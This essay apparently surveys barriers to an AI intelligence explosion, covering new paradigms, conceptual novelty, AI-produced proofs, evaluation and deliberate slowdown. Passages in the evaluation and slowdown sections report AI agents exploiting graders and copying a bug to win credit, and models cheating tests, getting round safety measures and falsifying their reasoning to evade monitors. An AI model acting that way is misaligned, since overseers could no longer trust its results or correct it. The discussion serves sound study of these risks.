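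Lambert also expected AI to work alongside people in research instead of taking over, which is what METR has found so far at Anthropic.

### Can AI find its own successor?

In response to this barrier, Genewein and colleagues argue that even AI below human level may speed up the search for better methods. Programs already help choose neural network designs and training settings. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve have produced new algorithms by using a language model to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the best versions.

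These automated searches need a score that rewards partial progress. A replacement for the transformer might score badly at first because it would lack the nine years of tuning that transformers have had. It might also show its advantage only in large runs, as the Chinchilla rule did. A search that kept only the best early results would discard it in either case.

More attempts could compensate for a low success rate. Suppose one serious attempt in 500 leads to a successor, and people make 50 attempts a year. Finding a successor would take ten years on average. If AI did most of the engineering and people could make 250 attempts a year, the average would fall to two years. This assumes there is enough compute to test every attempt and that their quality doesn't decline. If AI also proposed the ideas, and they were all variations on the transformer, the extra attempts might not help at all.

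Lambert doubted that AI would have the kind of idea that led to training GPT-3 or scaling up reinforcement learning for o1. He said those decisions came from a different process than the pursuit of better test scores. He described AI research as messy work that depends on intuition about data and on expensive runs that researchers start partly on a hunch. A commenter on his Interconnects essay, who considers a rapid software explosion likely, replied that AI that outperforms people at all of AI research would also be better at finding new paradigms.

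That is true by definition, but it assumes that current methods can produce such an AI. The commenter's argument about the stage before that is more useful. The *AI 2027* scenario assumed that AI able to do all the engineering would make research five times as fast, and that people without AI would need about five years to get from there to fully automated research. The commenter thought a threefold speed-up more likely, in which case those five years of research would take 20 months instead of 12.

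The same calculation applies if the missing step is a new paradigm that takes longer. At three times the normal speed, the five to 20 years of research that Sutskever forecasts would take between 20 months and about seven years. His forecast may already allow for some help from AI, in which case the time would fall by less. Even so, a barrier that seems likely to take people decades on their own could become a delay of several years.

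Given what METR found at Anthropic, AI probably already helps people search faster for a successor to the current paradigm. It is much less certain that AI could find one without them. If current methods can automate AI research only when people supply the ideas, the speed-up has a limit, and an intelligence explosion could not happen until a successor is found.

### A delay followed by a jump

A new paradigm could remove the barrier gradually or all at once. If it consists of additions to today's models, as Genewein and colleagues think possible, companies could introduce each one when it was ready, and progress might look much as it does now. Byrnes expects a more abrupt change. He thinks it may take very little further research, perhaps no more than 30 person-years, to get from the first impressive results of a brain-like algorithm to superintelligence.

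The main reason to expect a jump is that companies would already have the chips they needed. The largest known training run used about 500 times as many operations as Forethought estimates for a person's lifetime of learning. With the same compute, a method as efficient as human learning could therefore train about 500 learners, or one learner with about 500 times a person's lifetime of experience.

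A longer delay would make this effect larger. If total computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the world would have about 120 times as much after five years. That growth will probably slow, but even two years of it would multiply capacity almost sevenfold. So a limit on the current paradigm could delay an explosion but also make it faster.

Past changes give mixed evidence about how quickly a new paradigm would spread. Developers needed the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to build larger models, gather data and learn how to train them. Reasoning models spread much faster because developers could add the new training to networks they already had. A true replacement for the current paradigm would make much of the existing know-how obsolete, as the transformer did. It would also face Davidson's "paradigm tax", because nobody would have written about it yet. AI could shorten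 the work of tuning and testing it, but experiments would still take time.

For a jump to become an explosion, the new method would also have to open up enough improvements for AI researchers to find each one faster than the last. A young paradigm probably offers more easy improvements than an old one, which would raise the returns to research for a time. How long the returns stayed high would depend on the method, so nobody can estimate this before someone discovers the method.

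## Conceptual novelty

A successor to today's methods may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to produce such ideas, and they call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. Today's models learned about force and causality from people who had already worked out those concepts. They may be able to combine existing concepts faster than any person can and still be unable to form a basic concept of their own.

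The argument has four premises:

1. AI models inherit their concepts from human text.
2. New basic concepts come from contact with the world, not from descriptions of it.
3. Superintelligence requires such concepts.
4. A new concept is useful only after someone has tested it against physical reality, and such tests can't run faster than the physical processes involved.

If all four premises are true, AI could eventually improve no faster than experimental science. Genewein and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for the premises is uneven.

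### Does a new concept need an experiencing mind?

The second premise draws on *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) by Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with thirteen other researchers. Lerchner argues that computing with symbols is not a physical process in its own right. For example, the voltages in a chip vary continuously and count as ones and zeros only because engineers chose to read them that way. Lerchner thinks only a being with experiences can divide the world into meaningful states like these. Genewein and colleagues take this to imply that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts.

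But Lerchner's paper concludes only that AI can simulate consciousness without having it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends the argument against theories that tie a computation closely to its physical mechanism. It argues that even under those theories, someone has to decide which physical systems count as performing the same computation. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, requires only that a system sort raw data into new categories that improve its predictions, which it might do without experiencing anything.

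AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, seems to have formed chess concepts that were new to people. According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Schut and colleagues found such concepts in its network and developed a way to teach them to grandmasters. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a much simpler program that learns by interacting with its environment. It can infer hidden properties and use them in new situations. Electric charge is an example of a hidden property, since nobody can see it but it explains why some objects attract each other.

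The sociologist Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, thinks that deciding what counts as data, and inventing words for the unforeseen, requires membership of a community of working scientists. He accepts that computers can make discoveries, including some that people could never make, in closed domains such as chess, which has fixed rules and a definite result. But scientists have to work out which observations matter. When a program called BACON rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the 1980s, people had given it data that already fitted those laws.

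Raw data do not guarantee good concepts either. In July 2026, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data from several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese report on a *Nature* feature. Human text therefore can't be the only obstacle. Training that rewards accurate predictions may not lead a model to one simple law if a collection of separate rules predicts almost as well.

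### Models that know only the past

To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think this model would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but Newton could not have done it either. More than two centuries of new mathematics, instruments and measurements separate his *Principia* from general relativity, so the model's failure would not show a difference between AI and people. A fairer test would require only one step and give the model the evidence that was available when a person took it. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed testing whether a model trained on human knowledge up to 1911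 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

Several teams have trained models on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, gave a model with a training cutoff of 1900 some of the observations that later led to quantum mechanics, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. But Science and Technology Daily reports that the model failed in most attempts and mainly imitated the language of old physics texts.

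The failures are weak evidence because the models are small. One version of Hla's model has 3.3 billion parameters and can take in about 2,000 tokens at a time, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Nobody would expect a model of that size to make discoveries in physics even if it had been trained on modern textbooks. *Introducing talkie* presents a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. DeepSeek-V4's training set is more than 120 times as large as talkie's.

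A success would be hard to trust because later knowledge leaks into old text. The 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a collection of Chinese texts, supposedly from before 1424, in which 19% of the documents contained eighteenth-century editorial additions. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that talkie's developers avoided using modern AI tools to read scanned pages because these tools can insert present-day facts.

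Researchers can check for leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how unexpected descriptions of 2,344 historical events are to different models. For models trained on old text, the descriptions become more unexpected from around the cutoff date, as they should. But a model could pass this test and still have learned a crucial piece of later physics from a single modern footnote.

Large modern models have the opposite problem, because they already know the answers. Telling them to ignore everything after a certain date does not work reliably. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model with 20 billion parameters had to decide which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence instead of patching the old view. One pair was relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of an ether that fills space. The model chose correctly in 87% of trials when it could see the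 theories' names, but in only 48%, no better than guessing, when researchers disguised them. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula revealed which theory it was. With five examples and one fairly small model, the experiment is weak evidence about the best current systems, but it shows how easily a model can seem insightful when it is only recognizing a known answer.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes how a model trained on Classical Chinese answered questions about things outside its concepts. It explained the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade, in perfect grammar. However, a question about the internet contains no evidence about how the internet works, so even a brilliant scholar of the period would have had to guess. Hassabis's test would be more informative because some of the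 evidence for general relativity was available in 1911.

### The leap to new assumptions

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, explains why AI might fail such a test even with enough text and computing power. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases. Zahavy argues that neither could have produced general relativity, because Einstein had very little data to generalise from and could not derive the theory's basic assumptions from anything else. He reached them by abduction, which means proposing a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy traces this step to imagined physical sensation and concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of it. As a remedy, Zahavy suggests training AI in realistic simulated worlds.

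Other discoveries did not begin with bodily experience. In 1900, Max Planck explained the light given off by hot objects by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) points out that this assumption had no place in classical mechanics. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) argues that physical experience is only one way to ground new ideas, and that language models already train on what people with bodies have written.

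Models can abandon a familiar assumption when they have a reason to. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) gave them mathematical problems in which the conditions ruled out the usual answer and left only one correct structure. William Rowan Hamilton faced a problem of this form in 1843, when he had to give up the rule that a × b equals b × a to build a four-dimensional number system in which division works. Several models managed comparable steps. But Hamilton and Einstein had to decide for themselves which conditions to keep, and the researchers had already made that decision for the models.

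### What would count as a new idea?

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished between combining familiar ideas, exploring what an existing framework allows, and changing the framework itself. The abstraction barrier concerns only the last of these, so AI success at changing a framework is much stronger evidence against the barrier than success at the other two.

| Kind of creativity | Historical example | What would show that AI can do it |
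|---|---|---|
| Combining ideas | Using algebra to solve problems in geometry | A useful connection between fields that nobody had linked |
| Exploring a framework | Finding a new opening in chess | A proof of an open problem with known kinds of argument |
| Changing a framework | Giving up absolute time in relativity | A principle missing from earlier work that goes on to solve other problems |

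The last kind of evidence takes time to appear, because other researchers have to try the new principle on their own problems. Novelty alone is also not enough, because a model that goes beyond its training data will produce hallucinations as well as discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) finds no clean way to separate the two from within the model. A discovery is by definition missing from the training data, and the paper estimates how much is missing with a statistical method that Good developed from an idea of Turing's. If 10% of the observations in a sample are of facts that occur only once, the chance that the next observation is of an unseen fact is about 10%.

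Mathematics doesn't have this difficulty because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Mathematics is therefore the best place to look for new ideas from AI.

### The mathematics of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that such a flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months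 could not have influenced its model.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, a proof that needs no outside force, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes both this proof and a similar one for the related Euler equations, which they produced with Matei Coiculescu, as heavily AI-assisted. So even if Buckmaster is right about where OpenAI's method came from, AI may have helped to develop it. Because of the dispute, the first proof is poor evidence that AI can originate a method, but it is still strong evidence that AI can carry one out. All these proofs answer questions that people had already posed within an established theory.

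On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, and it has deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

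Nobody can yet say which of the proof's ideas are new. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. The proof could contain a concept that will change number theory, or it could be an enormous combination of known techniques. Its length slightly favours the second, since a good new concept usually makes arguments shorter. But machine-written code can be very long even when the idea behind it is simple.

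Experts have judged the originality of the Yang–Mills result more directly. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, whether the theory's particles must have a minimum mass, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on.

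The records for elliptic curves are a clearer case of exploration. An elliptic curve is a cubic equation whose rational solutions can often generate more. Its rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) explains that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

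In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In the most favourable judgement of AI's originality, Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force. He added that it still combined ideas from the existing literature and made no leap like Einstein's.

AI can therefore do far more than repeat what it has read. The results include many examples of combination and exploration, and perhaps a few small steps beyond an existing framework. None is yet a clear case of changing a framework, although the Riemann proof might be. The results also weaken the second premise, since AI reached the abstractions in the Erdős result without any contact with the physical world. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical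 creativity* (2026) argues that new mathematical content can arise in several ways, and that none of induction, deduction and abduction explains all of it.

### The need for physical experiment

In the natural sciences, even a correct idea needs testing. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but they expect confirmation to be much slower, a limit they call the "Embodied Bottleneck". Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects are slow to move, and nobody can precisely simulate a new organism or the weather over long periods.

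The need for new experiments limits the testing of ideas more than their invention. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers confirmed its prediction about the bending of starlight in 1919. But the theory also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. Existing measurements may contain other clues that nobody has understood, and AI could work through those before it had to wait for new experiments.

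Automation would shorten some of the wait for experimental results. Research groups are already building systems in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. Robots that run 24 hours a day might cut a year of measurement to a few months. But a study of how a drug affects people over five years would still take five years.

Physical experiments that take a fixed minimum time would cap the speed of progress. Genewein and colleagues apply this limit specifically to the loop in which AI improves its own hardware, which is a different loop from a software explosion.

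### From science to software

AI research takes place inside computers, so an AI system that trains a neural network can measure every parameter, change any part and repeat the run without relying on human descriptions. It can therefore learn directly from its subject, as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Large training runs still take months, and experiments must share a limited supply of chips, but these limits apply whether or not the ideas are new.

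The difficulty with the Riemann proof also doesn't arise for software. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, whereas a company can use a better learning algorithm without understanding it, as long as tests show that it works. An AI could even build on a concept that people have no word for.

Much of AI research may not need new basic concepts. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote established discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. Models solved more than 70% of the problems but arrived at the published solution less than 19% of the time, which suggests they were not simply remembering it. The models did well with familiar methods and failed when the solution required an analogy from a distant field. In Boden's terms, they could explore a framework but were worse at combining remote ideas.

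This weakness matters more if a few large ideas produced most past progress, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Yet neither idea needed a new basic concept. The transformer was a new arrangement of known parts. By 2014, translation systems already used attention, the mechanism that lets a network refer back to earlier words, but they still read text one word at a time. The transformer kept attention and removed the word-by-word reading. The Chinchilla rule came from exploring an existing method, through careful measurements of how models of different sizes improve with more data.

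Conceptually new ideas are much easier to recognise afterwards than to find. A thousand known techniques can form about 166 million groups of three, and no company could test more than a tiny fraction of them at large scale, so researchers have to guess which are worth testing. Models are still poor at this kind of invention. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), two models that had not seen a recent training method achieved only 15% and 2% of its gain.

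The abstraction barrier is unlikely to prevent a software explosion from starting, because AI can improve software a great deal with existing concepts. But it could end one early if AI ran out of useful combinations of those concepts and could not change the framework. The returns to research would then eventually fall below one, and AI would depend on people for its next large idea.

### Many systems working together

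Genewein and colleagues reply that a large group of AI systems might surpass human organisations even if each member stayed near human level. Science offers some support, since by their own account its concepts took a society-wide effort over millennia to develop. AI groups can also do a lot of work quickly. The 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

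The benefit of running more copies depends on why individual systems fail. If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the right concept, a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing it. If training has left all the systems unable to produce the concept, more copies make no difference.

A group also has to recognise the right concept when one of its members proposes it. Suppose a quick test wrongly approves one bad idea in a thousand. After a million attempts, about a thousand bad ideas would pass along with the good one, and the group would have to test them all more thoroughly. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this with little compute. In AI research, the final tests may be large training runs, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could run very few of them.

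Copies of one model also lack the varied experience of a human group. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much similar language models can gain by working together. They present large groups as a way to make progress despite the barrier, but suggest that removing it may take systems that learn through interaction. The two approaches could be combined in software. If each AI researcher kept learning from its own experiments, the members of a group would gradually come to know different things, some of which would not have come from people.

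## Measuring progress and checking results

A large group of AI researchers can build on its best ideas only if it can tell which ones they are. Genewein and colleagues made this a separate barrier, the evaluation problem, when they revised *From AGI to ASI*. Developers improve a model by measuring it, changing it and measuring it again. To continue past human level, they would need tests that cover general ability, give frequent numerical feedback and still work on systems more capable than the people testing them. Nobody knows how to build such tests. Without them, self-improvement could stall or make systems worse.

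A test can fail when two answers are both too advanced for the examiners to tell which is better. It can also fail when the system learns to pass the test without doing what the test was meant to check. The second failure is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once it becomes a target.

### How selection favours errors

Suppose a company tries many changes to its training code and keeps the one with the highest test score. Each change has a true value between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the test normally measures that value exactly. But one change in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the test, so it scores 100 but is worth nothing.

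| Changes tried | Winner's average score | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 10 | 91 | 1% | 90 |
| 100 | 99 | 10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 10,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | almost 0 |

When the company chooses from 1,000 changes, it does worse than if it had picked one at random, even though its scores have kept rising. If the flaw is ten times rarer, the same problem appears once the company tries ten times as many changes. If the number of changes doubles each time software efficiency doubles, exploitable flaws must become half as common each time to keep the risk the same.

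Ordinary random errors do much less harm. If they follow a bell curve and vary as much as the true values do, about half of the top-scoring change's lead over the average is luck, but the company still picks better changes as it tries more of them. Rare, large errors are the danger, because a thorough search for high scores is likely to find them.

### Worn-out benchmarks and exploited graders

Public benchmarks now saturate quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 did in about six months. Genewein and colleagues also list well-known tests of expert science, software engineering and advanced mathematics as examples.

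Once models get nearly everything right, chance can hide real differences between them. Suppose two equally good models each answer about 95% of the questions correctly on a 1,000-question exam. If their mistakes are unrelated, their scores will differ by at least one percentage point about a third of the time, which a developer could easily mistake for progress.

High scores can also be misleading. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. Reed cites a finding that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading. This can happen without any cheating, since code can pass every test and still be badly written.

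In other cases, AI systems have exploited the grader itself. Genewein and colleagues cite 2026 reports from METR and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, about groups of agents that had goals, an automatic evaluator and a great deal of compute. When the usual approaches failed, the agents looked for other ways to reach a high score. Automatic evaluators mostly cover behaviour that their designers expected, so they detect almost none of these alternatives. Genewein and colleagues doubt that these were isolated accidents, because testing general ability requires complicated software, where errors can occur in many places.

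Progress at Anthropic has sped up despite poor measurement, but people still judge much of the work. Evaluation would become a bigger problem if AI produced results faster than people could examine them.

### What a computer can check

The risk of a misleading result depends on the kind of work:

| Work | Usual check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A program examines every step of a proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended theorem |
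| Faster code | Run it and time it | Rare inputs on which it now fails |
| Software in general | Automatic tests, then human review | Untested inputs, hidden design problems |
| Training efficiency | Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Abilities that the score leaves out |
| Choice of research direction | Results months or years later | What another choice would have achieved |

Mathematics has the strongest check, but OpenAI's largest release of results shows the limits of that check. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints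 a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the mistake undermined one paper's argument and a construction on which the other two depended.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error because the false step would have failed the check.

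Lean code guarantees only the statement it proves. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed it did. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

A formal statement can also contain a mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the false version, but a mistake that made a theorem easier to prove might go unnoticed. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.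 The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of its exceptional cases.

The checking program can have bugs too, and AI has become good at finding them, according to Lean's creator (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent. Breitner (2026), who supervised Claude, reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used this checker on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Errors in statements therefore look like a bigger risk than errors in the checker.

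Human checking is much slower. If an expert needed two weeks for each of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, checking them all would take about 15 years of work. Finding results can be very cheap by comparison. In August, OpenAI released ten results, all with Lean proofs, and the model's search for solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at OpenAI's public prices (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*).

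AI is also making formal checking less work. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper. The same methods work for software. The engineers who built seL4, an operating-system core, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming (Langley 2026, *We have proof automation now*). But in early 2026, a general-purpose AI translated a widely used compression program into Lean and proved it correct for every possible input (de Moura 2026, *Lean*).

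AI researchers could use such proofs to make their code faster without introducing errors. But nobody can write "this model has better research judgement" as a theorem, so a company still needs experiments and experience to check that.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI will probably improve fastest at work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion requires only narrow capabilities, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI remained much less useful for most other work.

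In the model, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the speed of improvement by G%. Algorithmic progress accelerates if G, the feedback strength, is above one. The same 1% gain also changes how strongly further efficiency gains raise broad capabilities, by h%. Broad capabilities accelerate only if G + h is above one. If efficiency gains matter less and less outside research, h is negative.

If G is 1.2 and h is −0.3, then after ten doublings of efficiency, algorithms are improving four times as fast in percentage terms as at the start, but broad capabilities are improving at only half their initial rate.

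Reed expects something like this and calls it a "Goodhart Singularity". He argues that AI researchers isolated in a data centre could keep raising their test scores and appear to approach superintelligence while making little progress on anything outside the laboratory. For example, a model could write a test of how well its successor runs a restaurant, but if no model had ever run one, the models could not check whether higher scores meant the restaurant would be run better.

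Davidson answers such objections by arguing that AI could invent a learning method that works for most jobs. Reed doubts that researchers could tell which method was best without testing them on a varied set of real problems.

This part of Reed's argument is less convincing. AI companies have many different problems in programming, mathematics, games and their own offices, and can set some aside to test new learning methods. In September 2026, four months after Reed wrote, Astra needed fewer moves than people on most levels of games it had not seen before. Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow system could find an efficient learning method while trying to raise its benchmark scores, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broader progress.

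Economic evidence fits the distinction but does not prove it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Slow adoption could explain this just as well as AI's narrow ability.

Reed makes an exception for coding, where a company such as Anthropic uses its own tools and soon learns whether they are useful. The same is true of much AI research. His argument is therefore less relevant to whether software progress can accelerate than to what the resulting AI could do elsewhere.

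### How far efficiency alone could go

Training efficiency is one of the easiest targets to measure. Researchers choose a level of performance and calculate how much compute a new method needs to reach it. They can use an existing model's performance as the standard, so nobody has to judge work beyond human level. They can also check whether a cheaper version of a model does as well as the original. A company whose AIs could already do all its research could therefore rely on fairly simple tests while making those AIs cheaper to run, and then run more of them.

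If efficiency gains let a company run 100 times as many AI researchers of the same ability, research would be about 6 to 10 times as fast on Forethought's assumptions about the compute bottleneck. Software could improve enormously at that pace, but the AIs would increasingly repeat each other's work and wait for experiments. To get past those limits, the company would need better AI researchers and a way to recognise them.

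Comparisons with an existing model can also miss gradual losses. Suppose every doubling of efficiency slightly weakened an ability that the tests left out. After 20 doublings, which make software about a million times more efficient, a 1% loss each time would leave 82% of that ability, and a 5% loss each time would leave 36%. If the untested ability were research judgement, the company might not notice until its projects started to fail.

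### Automated tests, open-ended goals and AI reviewers

Genewein and colleagues suggest several ways to produce tests automatically. AI systems could compete against each other, or one system could set problems for another to solve. Developers can measure a chess program's progress by how often it beats its predecessor, even when both play far above human level. Another approach, used in the SuperARC test, is to generate puzzles of any chosen complexity.

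These methods can supply as many tests as developers want, but Genewein and colleagues consider combining them into a practical measure of general intelligence an open problem. A model could become very good at competitive games and puzzles without improving as a researcher. METR found that none of the AI tests designed by models were useful, which suggests that AI is not yet ready to take over this work.

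Developers could instead set an open-ended goal, such as making scientific discoveries, which would be much harder to meet without general ability. But discoveries are rare and take time to assess. Suppose one model succeeds in 50% of research projects and a newer one in 60%. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a company would need results from nearly 400 projects by each model. That is easy if each project takes an hour on one chip, but not if each requires months and a large training run.

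AI reviewers could reduce the number of projects that need such expensive tests. In the earlier example, if a reviewer caught 90% of the changes that exploited the test, the company could try 1,000 changes with the same 10% risk it previously had with 100. Three such reviewers whose errors were independent would together miss one exploiting change in 1,000. But if they were copies of the same model and missed the same changes, the three would catch no more than a single reviewer would.

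Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it earn credit for a much easier problem, and others copied it. Some agents objected without being told to, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters.

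The experiment shows that AI agents sometimes report cheating, but not that they do so reliably. These agents also had no power to stop the cheating, so the proposed remedy remains untested. Reviewers could join in the cheating, or other agents could talk them out of their objections.

How much evaluation slows an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI reviewers improve fast enough to keep up with the growing amount of work they have to check. If they do, evaluation adds work to each step but need not prevent acceleration. If they don't, the company has to rely more on human review and full-scale trials, which limit how quickly it can safely move to the next generation. Developers could measure this now by planting known errors in AI research and recording how many each new generation of reviewers finds. They would also need to test reviewers on flaws that AI systems had discovered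 for themselves, because reviewers may be much better at catching the kinds of mistakes people think to plant.

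## Deliberate slowdown

A deliberate slowdown is a decision, whereas the other barriers come from the way AI, research or hardware works. For example, a company that can't tell whether its newest AI is safe can choose whether to use it to develop the next one. A slowdown can therefore prevent an explosion even when every technical condition is met, but it is also easier to reverse than the other barriers, because the people who chose it can change their minds.

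Cunningham and colleagues warn that political and regulatory constraints could greatly slow AI deployment even if AI's feedback became strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But an explosion could take place entirely inside a company, so slower deployment wouldn't necessarily slow it. Stopping it would require measures that apply to internal research and training.

| Measure | What it can prevent | What can continue |
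|---|---|---|
| A company holds back a release | Use by customers | All internal research with the new model |
| A company stops internal research | Use of AI to build better AI at that company | Research at other companies |
| A country regulates AI | Whatever the law covers, at every company in the country | Research abroad, and anything the law leaves out |
| Countries make an agreement | The same activities in every country that joins | Secret research, and research in other countries |

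Holding back a release could even speed up research, because chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead. The company would lose income, but in a fast intelligence explosion the loss might not matter for many months.

### Models too dangerous to release

This distinction became important in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

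They gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning makes more capable models better at cheating on tests, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Advanced models also reveal less of their reasoning, or write a false account of it, which makes them harder for monitors to catch. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

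Staff also discussed keeping future leading models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would leave the feedback loop intact and let fewer outsiders see what the models could do. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. OpenAI's spokesperson made a narrower commitment, saying that new safety requirements could slow its model releases. The sources were anonymous and the tests are not public, so the report is better evidence of what employees believe than of how dangerous the models are.

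### What companies have promised

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the precautions each one requires. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, AI reaches the most serious level of self-improvement if it can act as a research scientist better than any human, or if it produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. At that level, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also reserved the right, under certain conditions, to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar precautions.

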